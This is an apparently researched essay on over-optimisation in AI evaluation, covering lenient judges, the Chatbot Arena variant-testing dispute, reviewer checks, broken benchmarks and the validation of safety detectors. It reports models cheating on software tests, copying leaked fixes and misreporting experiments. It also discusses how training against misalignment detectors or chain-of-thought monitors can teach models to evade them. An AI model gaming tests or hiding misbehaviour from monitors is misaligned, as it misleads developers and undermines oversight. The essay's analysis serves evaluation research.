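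A judge can also achieve a low false-pass rate by failing everything, so the rate means little without the number of successes recognised. Both rubrics missed eight of the ten real successes. Only two of the eight cases that passed under the new rubric were real successes, so a developer who relied on this judge would mostly choose failures.

On WebShop, a simulated online shop, false passes fell only from 23 to 22 out of 47. The new rubric ranked purchases slightly better, but its scores were further from the true scores on average. The method still makes sense, because true outcomes can correct a judge that rewards a confident closing message. A stronger judge might benefit more. The study did not test what happens when developers select agents by the new rubric. Such selection would favour any agent that had learned to sound as if it met the five criteria.

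### The case for using judges anyway

The alternatives to language-model judges also have drawbacks. Wahi criticises these judges but calls them the only scalable option for evaluating meaning. One round of improvement on his hundred-case test set took about 45 million tokens of evaluation, far more text than people could read after every prompt edit. Quinn and colleagues add that checking the true outcome can be harmful in a live system, where it might mean issuing a refund or placing an order just to grade the agent.

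Fixed rules also produce errors. One of Wahi's tests required an extracted passage to share at least half its words with a reference passage, so it failed correct answers that left out standard wording. Arena used fixed rules to measure how quickly agents recovered from command-line errors. The rules counted correct tests and empty searches as failures, and missed errors inside longer commands. In October 2026, Arena replaced the rules with a language-model judge that considers the purpose and result of each command.

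Using a judge is therefore often reasonable, and the risk depends mainly on how the developer uses its verdicts. A lenient judge can still remove the worst half of a varied set of candidates. It is much less reliable for choosing among the last few good ones, or for scoring thousands of revisions by a system that learns which outputs the judge rates highly.

### Leaderboards as selection across companies

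A public leaderboard spreads the selection loop across many companies. Each company tests its own variants and releases one, the leaderboard ranks the released models, and customers and journalists focus mostly on the highest-ranked ones. No participant sees the whole process, so nobody knows how many candidates the winner has beaten. About two years after the site's launch, LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reported more than 400 public models and more than 300 tests of models before release.

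Suppose a company privately tests 27 equally good variants, and each rating has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of 27 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.0, so the company can expect its best rating to be about 20 points too high. If a rival tests one equally good model once, the company's best rating will be higher than the rival's 27 times out of 28. Even if the company's variants were all 20 points worse than the rival's model, its best rating would still be higher about half the time.

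An error of 10 points is realistic. When most matches are close, a Bradley–Terry rating based on n votes has a standard error of roughly 350 ÷ √n points, or 10 points for about 1,200 votes.

### The Chatbot Arena dispute

Chatbot Arena's selection problems became widely known in April 2025, when Meta released its Llama 4 models. One of them, Maverick, reached second place. Users were confused because it did not seem better than models ranked below it, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*. Meta had submitted a version "optimized for conversationality", not the one it released to the public. The site's operators said that Meta should have made this clearer, in a statement quoted by the software developer and blogger Simon Willison (2025). They published more than 2,000 of the model's matches, added the public version to the site and promised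 to update their policies. The public version ranked below older models such as GPT-4o, TechCrunch reported that month.

Singh and colleagues published their audit of the leaderboard soon afterwards. They combined records of two million matches and 243 models, and sampled live matches between January and March 2025 to identify models under test. They found 27 private variants from Meta before Llama 4's release, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for image tasks. Companies could test many variants and publish only the best result. The researchers disclose that many of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

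Singh and colleagues simulated a company that tests several variants and keeps the best, but their results conflict. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in their summary and about 50 points from 20 in their main text. The first result would require the scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second only about 27. Arena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily. Arena's own estimate was a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The formula above gives about 14 points for the same case, so Arena's figure is plausible as an estimate of the gain from luck alone.

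Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on the real site. They submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped and that the difference was ordinary noise. A gap of 17 points is unremarkable when the standard errors are about 11 points, but a company that publishes the higher of two such ratings exploits that noise and gains about 6 points on average.

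In another test, two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097. That gap is about twice its standard error, so the versions may really have differed in how much voters liked them.

Arena's main defence is that it keeps collecting votes after a model's release, so any advantage from luck disappears. This is right in principle, but it may take a while. If a rating is 20 points too high after 1,200 votes, and Arena adds 2,000 fresh votes to the old ones, the rating will still be about 7.5 points too high on average. Discarding the pre-release votes would remove the bias at once.

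Fresh votes cannot remove an advantage that comes from voters' tastes. If the best of 27 variants won because it was chattier, new voters with the same tastes will prefer it too. Arena argues that any substantial gain must come from a real improvement, and that helping companies find their best models is good. This is true only to the extent that Arena's voters prefer what other users need. The customised version of Maverick suggests that voters' preferences and other users' needs can differ.

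Private tests also give companies real prompts to learn from. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the site's data. Prompts often recur, and 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word the following month.

To test how much such data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a model with 7 billion parameters, varying only the share of training examples that came from Arena. With no Arena examples, the model won 23.5% of comparisons with a Llama model on Arena-Hard. It won 42.7% when 30% of the examples came from Arena, and 49.9% when 70% did. Scores on MMLU, a general multiple-choice test, fell slightly, from 66.5% with no Arena examples to 64.4% in the 30% version and 65.9% in the 70% version.

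Arena pointed out that this experiment used a fixed set of prompts and a language-model judge, so it did not measure gains on the live site. The result also does not show whether the gain came from a better grasp of what these users ask or from a style that the judge likes. But it is good evidence that training on Arena data can greatly improve results on Arena-style prompts without improving general knowledge.

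Singh and colleagues disagreed with Arena about whether access to testing was fair. Arena said it had published its testing policy in March 2024, that any company could submit as many variants as the site had room for, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. Singh and colleagues believed only some companies knew they could submit several variants. The two sides also disagreed about how much open models appeared on the site. Arena said the researchers had put the figure at 8.8% when it was really 40.9%. The paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and a further 29.7% for models with public weights, so most of that disagreement is about definitions.

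### What the operators changed

In its reply, Arena promised that if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would label a model's score as provisional until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated 30 April, extends a similar label, "preliminary", to any model tested before its release, however many variants the company tried. To address the problem with Llama 4, it also requires a company that wants a score shortly before a public release to confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. Arena removes the model if they differ.

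Singh and colleagues mainly recommended that Arena permanently publish every result, including those of private variants, and cap the number of variants, for instance at three at a time. Arena has not adopted this. Under the rules in force in October 2026, set out in its *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, companies can still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model during testing.

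Arena has defended this by saying that it publishes only the score of the model that a company releases. Willison objected that a company can use the scores to choose which model to release. He added that hiding the other results deprives the public of useful information about how well the company builds models. Publishing the number of variants each company tested would at least let readers estimate how much luck had helped the winner.

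### What a ranking can still show

Moritz Hardt, who helped design the Ladder, has written a book about benchmarks. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes his view that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable, and his interest in why they have driven progress anyway. Part of his answer is that rankings can be reliable when scores are not. On the new ImageNet test set built by Recht and colleagues, for example, every model's accuracy fell but the models' order hardly changed. The old scores therefore overstated accuracy on new photographs but could still usually be used to choose the better of two models.

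Models keep their order in such cases because the error is similar for all of them, so Hardt's argument is less reassuring when the errors differ between models. If one company publishes the best of 27 variants and another publishes its only one, the first company's rating gets an extra 20 points and the ranking changes.

Changes to the test can also alter a ranking. Non-English prompts grew from 23.9% of Arena's total in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, while the site stopped testing many older models. Singh and colleagues simulated four models during a shift from one kind of task to another. Retiring one model halfway through changed the final order, because its results reflected only the earlier mix of tasks. The simulation used model strengths chosen to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often this happens on Arena.

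Two copies of the same model can finish five places apart on a crowded leaderboard, so small differences in rank are weak evidence. A lead of 100 points is far too large to come from the kind of luck in the 27-variant example. It is strong evidence that Arena's voters prefer the leading model's answers, though the reason could be the style of those answers.

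## How reviewers can detect over-optimisation

A model can top a ranking because it is better, because it was lucky, because its developers fitted it to the test, or because the judges like its style. The published score looks the same in all four cases. Reviewers of a paper, model release or automated search therefore need a record of how the developer chose the winner, and they need to test it in ways the developer did not use to choose it.

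### What the record must show

A useful record contains four things:

1. The number of candidates, including abandoned runs, repeat runs with new random seeds, and variants from earlier stages of the project.
2. Who saw which scores, and when. In an automated search, this includes the agents.
3. The rule for choosing the winner.
4. Evidence, such as a dated file, that the developer fixed the rule and the number of candidates before seeing any scores.

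Reviewers can use the number of candidate models to estimate how much luck has inflated the top score. If a model is right 80% of the time, its score on 5,000 examples has a standard error of 0.57 percentage points. The best of 10 equally good, independent models will then score about 0.9 points too high on average, the best of 100 about 1.4 and the best of 1,000 about 1.8. Related models make similar mistakes, so their top score is less inflated. A developer who chooses the metric after seeing the results has more chances of a lucky result, up to 100 with 20 models and five metrics.

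The second item matters because a test set is no longer held out once its scores influence a decision, even if the paper still calls it that. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) examined two AI systems that carry out machine-learning research and write the paper. Both systems chose which experiments to report using an internal reward that favoured good test results, even when the training or validation results were weak. Both also sometimes invented a dataset, or used only part of the one provided, without mentioning it in the paper.

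Such choices are hard to detect in a finished paper. When Luo and colleagues had a language model look for methodological flaws, it was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, which is about chance, and 74% of the time when also given the logs and code.

An auditor with 74% accuracy would still raise many false alarms if flaws were uncommon. Suppose one paper in ten is flawed, and the auditor flags 74% of flawed papers and clears 74% of sound ones. Out of 1,000 papers, it would flag 74 flawed ones and 234 sound ones. A flag is therefore a reason to examine a paper more closely, not to reject it.

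The record shows what could have gone wrong. Four tests help to find out what did:

| Test | A lucky score | Overfitting to a reused test set | A measure that rewards the wrong thing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh examples of the same kind | Exposes it | Exposes it | Misses it |
| A different measure of the same quality | Exposes it if the examples are fresh | Exposes it if the examples are fresh | Exposes it unless both measures share the fault |
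| Reading the highest-scoring outputs | Misses it | Mostly misses it | Exposes it if the fault is visible |
| Independent reproduction | Exposes luck in training, but not in the test examples | Often exposes it | Misses it |

### A fresh test of the same kind

Suppose the chosen model scored 82.0% on the validation set and scores 79.5% on held-out data, with 5,000 examples in each. The standard error of the difference is

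√(0.820 × 0.180 ÷ 5,000 + 0.795 × 0.205 ÷ 5,000) = 0.0079, or 0.79 percentage points

The gap of 2.5 points is therefore about 3.2 standard errors. If nobody had used either set to train or choose the model, and both were equally hard, chance would produce a drop this large about once in 1,300 tries. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 1.0 to 4.0 points.

A gap of 2.5 points is strong evidence that the validation score was too high, but reviewers need the record of models tried to judge the cause. If the developer picked the best of 100 equally good, independent models, luck alone would produce a gap of 1.4 points on average, and a gap of at least 2.5 points about one time in 25. With 1,000 such models, a gap that large would occur about one time in eight. If the developer claims to have tried only three, the reviewer should suspect repeated use of the validation set, training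 on its examples, or an incomplete record.

The gap may also arise because the held-out examples are harder. A reviewer can check this by testing an older model that nobody trained or selected using either set. If its score is also about 2.5 points lower on the held-out set, the difference in difficulty explains the gap.

The winning model may still be the best available even if its score falls to 79.5% on held-out examples. To find out, the reviewer would have to test the runners-up on the same examples. If the developer then switches to one of them, that model needs its own test on fresh examples.

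The main drawback is the amount of data required. With 500 examples in each set, the standard error would be 2.5 points and the same gap would be very weak evidence. Each set would need about 29,000 examples for a one-point gap to reach three standard errors.

Fresh examples also fail to expose memorisation if the model saw them in training. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan of two widely used code benchmarks. They compared models' performance on the examples most and least similar to the training data and found gaps of 32% to 62.5%. Some of that gap may be because common kinds of problem are easier, but reviewers who know what the training data contained can use the same comparison.

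### A different measure of the same quality

Fresh examples cannot reveal a fault in the measure itself, so the reviewer needs a second measure that the developer did not use for training or selection. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried this with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source software projects. A model reads a description of a bug or a requested change and writes a patch, which automated tests then check.

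In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests, and 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier. The maintainers did not know which patches were AI-written. They approved only 68% of the human patches, so METR divided the models' approval rates by 0.68, which raised a rate of 34% to 50%. The models' approval rate was on average 24 percentage points below the automated score after this adjustment, and 35 points below it before.

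Expert reviewers can raise false alarms. The 68% figure means that they rejected about a third of the patches that the projects had already accepted. This figure comes from only 47 patches, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 81%, and the adjusted rate of 50% could be anywhere from 42% to 62%. METR's confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty.

A single comparison can show that a test is too lenient, but not that developers have over-optimised it. To detect over-optimisation, the reviewer needs to check at several points along the run whether the proxy score keeps rising while the second measure levels off or falls. METR's study comes close to allowing this check, because it covers five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Both measures rose, but maintainer approval rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated test score, with a standard error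 of 5.5. When METR kept only the models that had led the field at release, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. The study is therefore good evidence that the automated tests are lenient, but it does not show that patches had stopped improving as scores rose.

The proxy and a second measure can correlate less among the top candidates even without over-optimisation, so a reviewer can easily raise a false alarm. If the two measures are normally distributed with an overall correlation of 0.9, their correlation among the top tenth by proxy score is only about 0.65. The top candidates differ less from each other, so noise makes up more of the difference between them. A better warning sign is a top group that does worse on the second measure than the group just below it, which is the idea behind the tail calibration statistic for best-of-n. Detecting this takes many judgements,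 because even with 200 pass-or-fail verdicts in each group, the standard error of the difference can be as high as 5 percentage points.

A second measure misses any fault it shares with the first, as OpenAI's A/B test did when user ratings were used for both training and testing. It also stops being a useful check once developers start selecting models by it. *SWE-Gate* (2026) turns requirements that maintainers raised in code review into automated tests, which makes it practical to run a stricter measure on every candidate. If developers begin to choose models by that score, reviewers will need another measure to check it.

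### Reading the highest-scoring outputs first

Selection concentrates exploits at the top of the ranking. Suppose 20 of 10,000 outputs are exploits, and all 20 are among the 100 highest scores. A reviewer who reads the top 100 will see all of them, while one who reads 100 outputs at random has an 18% chance of seeing at least one.

Reviewers should also read the log of how the model produced each output, because a copied answer can look like good work. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* describes how IQuest-Coder, a fairly small model, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench. The test environment had accidentally included each project's later history, and the model looked up existing fixes there. An outside developer discovered this after the release. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model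 got about a quarter of its correct answers this way. Counting those as failures lowers its claimed score from 81.4% to about 61%.

Some scores are suspicious before anyone reads an output. In the cache-policy search, a program that should have discarded most of the cache did exactly as well as the full cache. Reviewers can also design a test so that cheating produces a suspicious score. Luo and colleagues randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the labels in a test set. With 20% flipped, even a model that has learned the true rule perfectly should score only about 80%, so a much higher score would mean it had used the test labels. Neither research system produced such a score.

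After finding an exploit, the reviewer has to decide how to count it, and this choice greatly affected the results of METR's (2026) evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It counted a run as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a forbidden strategy. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software.

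| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside METR's reliable range |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it does not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of the model's capabilities. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model gets points. Counting it as failure may underestimate ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had been unable to cheat. Discarding the attempts would be fair only if the model cheated equally often on tasks it could and couldn't solve, which seems unlikely. Discarding them also left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks.

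The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or longer, so a handful of disputed runs can move the estimate a long way. METR instead used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. Developers who report a single score should also publish the number of cheating attempts and the score under each way of counting them.

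Reviewers cannot tell by reading outputs whether a model is good or scored well by luck. This method also misses faults that reviewers find appealing, such as subtle flattery, and exploits that earn good scores but not the highest ones.

### Reproduction by someone who never saw the scores

The simplest form of reproduction is to rerun the winning code with a new random seed. This shows whether the first training run was lucky, but a recipe that developers have fitted to a test set will still do well on that set. A stronger check is to have another team reproduce the result from only a short description of the method and the training data. This worked well in the compression experiments with Claude, although the overfitting there was unusually crude. Repeating the whole search is a poor substitute, because two searches can produce nearly the same inflated result.

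Differences in test setup can also make a reproduction fail, even without over-optimisation. The Decoder's article on benchmarks reports an analysis of these differences by the research organisation Epoch AI. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, one model scored between 74% and 80% depending on the settings. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the software that gives the model its tools and instructions moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The open model GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on GPQA-Diamond with some hosting companies and below 40% with others, partly because of cut-off responses and wrongly transmitted settings.

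These differences are much larger than the 2.5-point gap in the earlier example. The reviewer should therefore reproduce an established model's score in the same setup before treating a failed reproduction as evidence of overfitting. Epoch AI says that tracking down the causes of such differences is laborious and costly, and is one of the main reasons independent evaluations of open models take so long.

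Reviewers also vary in how independent they are. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### When the benchmark itself is at fault

OpenAI's audits show how a widely used benchmark can stop distinguishing better models from worse ones. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the company's review of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description did not mention.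 One test, for example, required a specific function name that did not appear in the description.

The benchmark has 82 flawed problems, 16% of the total. If a model without inside knowledge failed all of them, it could score at most about 84%. The best published score was 80.9%, which left little room for legitimate improvement. Selecting for scores above about 84% would favour models that had seen the answers.

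OpenAI found signs that models had already seen some of the test problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, and on one of them its reasoning drew on release notes for a later version of the software. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. For some problems, all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description. GPT-5 had been given the answers, so OpenAI used another model to check that it had not revealed too much. The exercise shows that the models had seen some of the problems, but it did not measure how much this raised their scores.

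The audit covered only problems that o3 tended to fail, so it could find tests that reject correct solutions but was unlikely to find tests that accept wrong ones. METR's maintainers mostly reviewed patches that had passed, and they found tests that accept wrong solutions. A reviewer who examines only a model's failures, or only its successes, is likely to miss one of these faults.

OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, where the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited that benchmark too, as described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer study. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the benchmark), while human engineers, five for each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken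 and withdrew its recommendation. The true share could be higher, since nobody closely examined the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes only the sound ones scores at most 70%. A model with 80.3% must therefore have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the benchmark. Lenient tests could explain most of these passes, because the engineers named them as the most common fault in 9.4% of all tasks. OpenAI's agents put that figure at only 4.1%, so an automated audit may be weakest at finding the faults that inflate scores.

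A team at the University of California, Berkeley, tested benchmarks for a more basic weakness by checking whether an agent could get a high score without doing any of the work. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the team's program scored at or near 100% on six benchmarks, about 98% on a seventh and 73% on the eighth, without solving a single task. In their later paper, Wang and colleagues extended the test to ten benchmarks, got near-perfect scores on nine and found 219 separate flaws.

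The Berkeley results show that an agent could exploit these benchmarks, but they don't establish that any model on a leaderboard did so. They are still a good reason to read the outputs behind a high score. Many of the flaws can be repaired. On four benchmarks with a sound basic design, repeated rounds of attack and repair reduced the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10%, and on two of them it reached zero within three rounds. However, the same tool looked for the remaining exploits, so a different attacker might find more.

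### Peer review as a selection loop

Scientific publishing is a selection loop too. Authors try many experiments and submit the best results, reviewers score the papers, and later researchers build on the ones that conferences and journals accept. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* models what happens when reviewers don't have time to verify every claim. Let T be a paper's scientific value and Δ the error when reviewers judge it by proxies such as benchmark gains or technical-looking prose. If reviewers verify a share q of papers, the model gives

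score = T + (1 − q) × Δ

correlation between score and value = 1 ÷ √(1 + (1 − q)² × r)

where r is the variance of Δ divided by the variance of T. The share q is the reviewers' capacity divided by the work needed to verify every claim, up to a maximum of 1. When AI tools make papers cheaper to write, the number of claims rises, q falls and the correlation drops. The correlation also drops as a field matures and real improvements become smaller, because r then grows.

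The formula is probably too optimistic. It treats every paper as partly verified, although the model's own description has reviewers verify some papers fully and judge the rest by proxy. In that case the variance of the error shrinks in proportion to 1 − q, not its square, and the formula should contain (1 − q) × r. The difference is largest when reviewers verify most papers, as these figures for r = 4 show:

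| Share of papers verified | Correlation in the published formula | Correlation if each paper is either verified or not |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| 10% | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| None | 0.45 | 0.45 |

A small share of unverified papers can therefore do considerable damage. The winner's curse concentrates that damage near the top of the ranking, where editors and prize committees look.

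The model's second part concerns authors, who divide their effort between real work and improving how the paper looks. If e is the share that goes into real work, an author's payoff is

f(e) + (1 − q) × γ × (1 − e)

where f(e) is the reward for real work and γ measures how well polishing pays when nobody verifies the paper. Suppose f(e) = 2e − e² and reviewers verify nothing. With γ = 1, the author does best by putting half the effort into real work. If AI writing tools raise γ to 3, the best choice is to do no real work at all, unless reviewers verify more than a third of papers. This collapse doesn't depend on how reliable the field's scores have been so far, so a conference's good reputation offers no protection.

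These results come from a simple model, not from measurements of real conferences. The paper suggests ways to measure the model's quantities, for instance by rerunning published experiments and comparing the original gains with the new ones. Until someone does, the model is most useful for understanding which changes would help. The paper's main practical conclusion is that AI tools should rerun code, repeat experiments with new seeds and look for data leaks. A tool that imitates human reviews would produce more verdicts without verifying more papers.

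### Checklists, preregistration and audit trails

Conferences and benchmark designers have tried or proposed safeguards that take less work than full verification, but there is little evidence about how well they work. *Preventing the Collapse* cites a 2024 experiment at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, in which a language model helped authors complete the conference's checklist. Compliance improved, but authors could pass the model's checks with invented justifications. A checklist that accepts written explanations is itself a proxy that authors can optimise for.

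The Berkeley team's checklist for benchmark designers has 30 yes-or-no questions. Most concern possible weaknesses, such as whether the agent can reach the answers or affect the scoring. The last group asks designers to attack their own benchmark before release. Answers to these questions are harder to fake because an attack either works or fails. The team's results on repairing benchmarks came from its automated tool, so they do not show how much the checklist helps people who use it by hand.

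Preregistration, which means publishing the plan for an experiment before seeing the results, would show whether a developer fixed the selection rule in advance. *Preventing the Collapse* mentions it as an option for materials research, where experiments take a long time to repeat, but does not measure its effect. The clearest support is a mathematical result from Bertran and colleagues, who could guarantee small errors for their one-bit experiments only because they had fixed the number of submissions and improvements beforehand. Preregistration does not fix a bad measure, since a developer can register a flawed score and follow the plan exactly.

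Audit trails have the best direct evidence, which is the rise from 51% to 74% in Luo and colleagues' experiment. The experiment tested how well a language model found known types of flaw, not whether developers behave better when they have to hand over their logs. It also covered only two research systems, both working on artificial tasks. An audit trail is more trustworthy if a separate program writes the log and keeps the test labels hidden, as in AIRA2, because the agent then has less chance to alter the log or the labels.

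Ganhotra argues that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail. The trail would include what reviewers found wrong with the benchmark, which unstated requirements its tests impose, how its designers checked for leaks, and each model's score on the cleaner tasks. He points out that OpenAI published the findings of its two audits but not its verdict on each task, so others cannot recalculate the scores. Companies' private benchmarks are even harder to check. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal coding test but disclosed nothing about the test's contents or vetting.

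These checks take a lot of skilled work. To build SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems, about 5,100 reviews in all, and at least 16% of the problems it kept were later found to be flawed. The later audits required at least 800 more reviews for SWE-bench Verified and about 1,400 for SWE-bench Pro. Publishing the verdict on each task would at least save other reviewers from repeating this work.

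*Preventing the Collapse* proposes to save effort by auditing only a small random sample of accepted papers, on the theory that even a low chance of an audit will deter exaggeration. This depends on the size of the penalty. If 5% of papers are audited, the penalty must be 19 times what an author gains by exaggerating before exaggeration stops being worthwhile. Yet the paper also recommends that conferences publish audit results as corrections rather than punishments, which would weaken the deterrent. Random audits would still show how often accepted results fail. The paper warns that audits requiring a lot of computing power may disadvantage poorer research groups, and recommends shared facilities and less demanding tests.

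## Selecting models on safety tests

Developers also test models for misbehaviour, such as deceiving users or breaking an operator's rules. A model can pass because it behaves well or because the test misses its misbehaviour, and developers can't tell from the score which is true. How many bad models pass depends on the test, how common bad candidates are, and what the developer does after a failure.

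### What a pass is worth

Suppose a test catches 90% of bad models and wrongly fails 5% of good ones. If b is the share of candidates that are bad, Bayes' rule gives

share of passing models that are bad = 0.10 × b ÷ (0.10 × b + 0.95 × (1 − b))

How reassuring a pass on a safety test is depends on the share of candidates that are bad. Take a test that passes 10% of bad candidates and 95% of good ones. If 20% of 1,000 candidates are bad, 20 bad ones and 760 good ones pass, so about 2.6% of those that pass are bad. If 95% are bad, 95 bad ones and about 48 good ones pass, so 67% of those that pass are bad.

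*Calibrating alignment evals* notes that a 97% pass rate means something very different if the test's sensitivity, the share of bad models it catches, is 60% rather than 99%. In the first example above, a sensitivity of 60% would raise the share of bad models among those that pass to 9.5%, while 99% would lower it to 0.3%. The overall pass rate would be 84% or 76% respectively, so developers could not easily tell from it which kind of test they had. The paper suggests measuring sensitivity with model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave. Faults that arise by accident may be harder to catch than planted ones.

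### Redrawing a candidate or revising it

After a failure, a developer can discard the model and build new ones, each independently, until one passes. The first model to pass is a random draw from all the candidates that would pass, so the chance that it is bad is still 2.6% in the first case and 67% in the second, however many attempts it took. Getting a pass takes an average of 1.3 candidates in the first case and seven in the second, where bad candidates are more common.

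The developer can instead keep the failed model and revise it until it passes. Some revisions remove the fault, while others only stop it from showing on the test. If revision truly repairs a share r of the bad models that fail, and every model passes in the end, then

share of passing models that are bad = b × (0.10 + 0.90 × (1 − r))

| Response to a failure | 20% of candidates bad | 95% of candidates bad |
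|---|---|---|
| Redraw | 2.6% | 67% |
| Revise, repairing none | 20% | 95% |
| Revise, repairing half | 11% | 52% |
| Revise, repairing 90% | 3.8% | 18% |

When 20% of candidates are bad, revising failed candidates leaves more bad models than drawing new ones, unless revision repairs about 97% of the faults that the test catches. When 95% are bad, revision only has to repair a third of those faults to do better. The developer cannot tell from the test whether revision has repaired a fault or hidden it, because the model passes either way.

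Retesting an unchanged model also raises the share of accepted models that are bad, if the test's errors vary at random between runs. If the developer accepts any model that passes at least once in five tries, a bad model has a 41% chance of being accepted, and in the first case 9% of the accepted models will be bad.

### Validating against a detector or training against it

The 2025 post *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues from this contrast that developers should use a detector to accept or reject finished models, but never as part of the training objective. In its example, 90% of training ideas produce a misaligned model, meaning one whose aims differ from those its developers intended. The detector correctly classifies 90% of aligned models and 90% of misaligned ones. If developers keep trying new ideas until a model passes, that model has a 50% chance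 of being aligned.

If the developer adds a penalty for failing the test to the training objective, the post puts the chance at only about 10%, no better than with no test. This estimate assumes that every misaligned model that fails is very close to another misaligned model that passes, so a small change to the weights is enough to pass. The 50% follows from Bayes' rule, but the post acknowledges that the 10% is a judgement about how training would behave. The post compares this to a donor who wants to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Asking passers-by to translate a phrase works well, but if the donor puts the phrase on a poster beforehand, anyone can look up the answer.

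Developers usually use earlier scores to decide which candidate to try next. According to the post, this can lead to overfitting, but the problem is much smaller in practice. The small amount of overfitting on ImageNet supports that view, but the cache-policy search does not, because it found an exploit using only scores and selection. A search that builds each candidate on the last one that passed can therefore put heavy optimisation pressure on a detector, even if the detector is never part of a training objective.

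The post also concedes that redrawing helps little when good models are rare and the detector is weak. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass, a passing model has a 2% chance of being aligned. Several independent detectors would help. In the example where 95% of candidates are bad, 67% of the models that pass one test are bad, compared with 17% of those that pass two independent tests of the same quality and 2% of those that pass three. If all three tests miss the same bad models, the share stays near 67%.

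### Objections to the distinction

A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, rejects both the rule that developers should never train on a safety measure and the rule that they always should. It writes Bayes' rule in terms of odds:

odds that a passing model is good = odds before the test × (chance that a good model passes ÷ chance that a bad model passes)

Training on the test usually makes the second factor smaller, but it may improve the first. When 95% of candidates are bad, redrawing gives odds of 1 to 2. Suppose that training on the test raises the share of good models from 5% to 40%, but makes the test useless because every model now passes. The odds are then 2 to 3, slightly better than redrawing. According to the reply, such gains are likely mainly early in training, when a model is too weak to get round the test and its values may still be easy to shape. This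 is plausible, but the argument rests on thought experiments, so it does not show how often training would improve the odds.

The reply also argues that attempts are not independent, as a commenter on the original post had objected. The same people come up with all the ideas, using the same understanding of the problem, so one failure suggests that the others may fail too. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that 20% or 95% of its candidates are bad. A model that passes on the first attempt has a 12% chance of being bad. If three models fail and the fourth passes, that chance is 61%, because the failures make the 95% figure more likely. This gives reviewers another reason to ask how many candidates there were.

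Cost is also a constraint, because a developer that can afford only one or two large training runs cannot discard seven. The reply recommends using a good test on cheaper throwaway runs to learn which training ideas to abandon, rather than redrawing from the whole list.

People disagree most about how strict the rule should be for chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Developers monitor this reasoning for misbehaviour. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), says that developers should train only on a model's final output and never on the technique they use to detect misbehaviour, because this would teach the model to defeat that technique. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively favours more openness to training on measures of desired behaviour, while accepting that this also partly rewards hidden misbehaviour.

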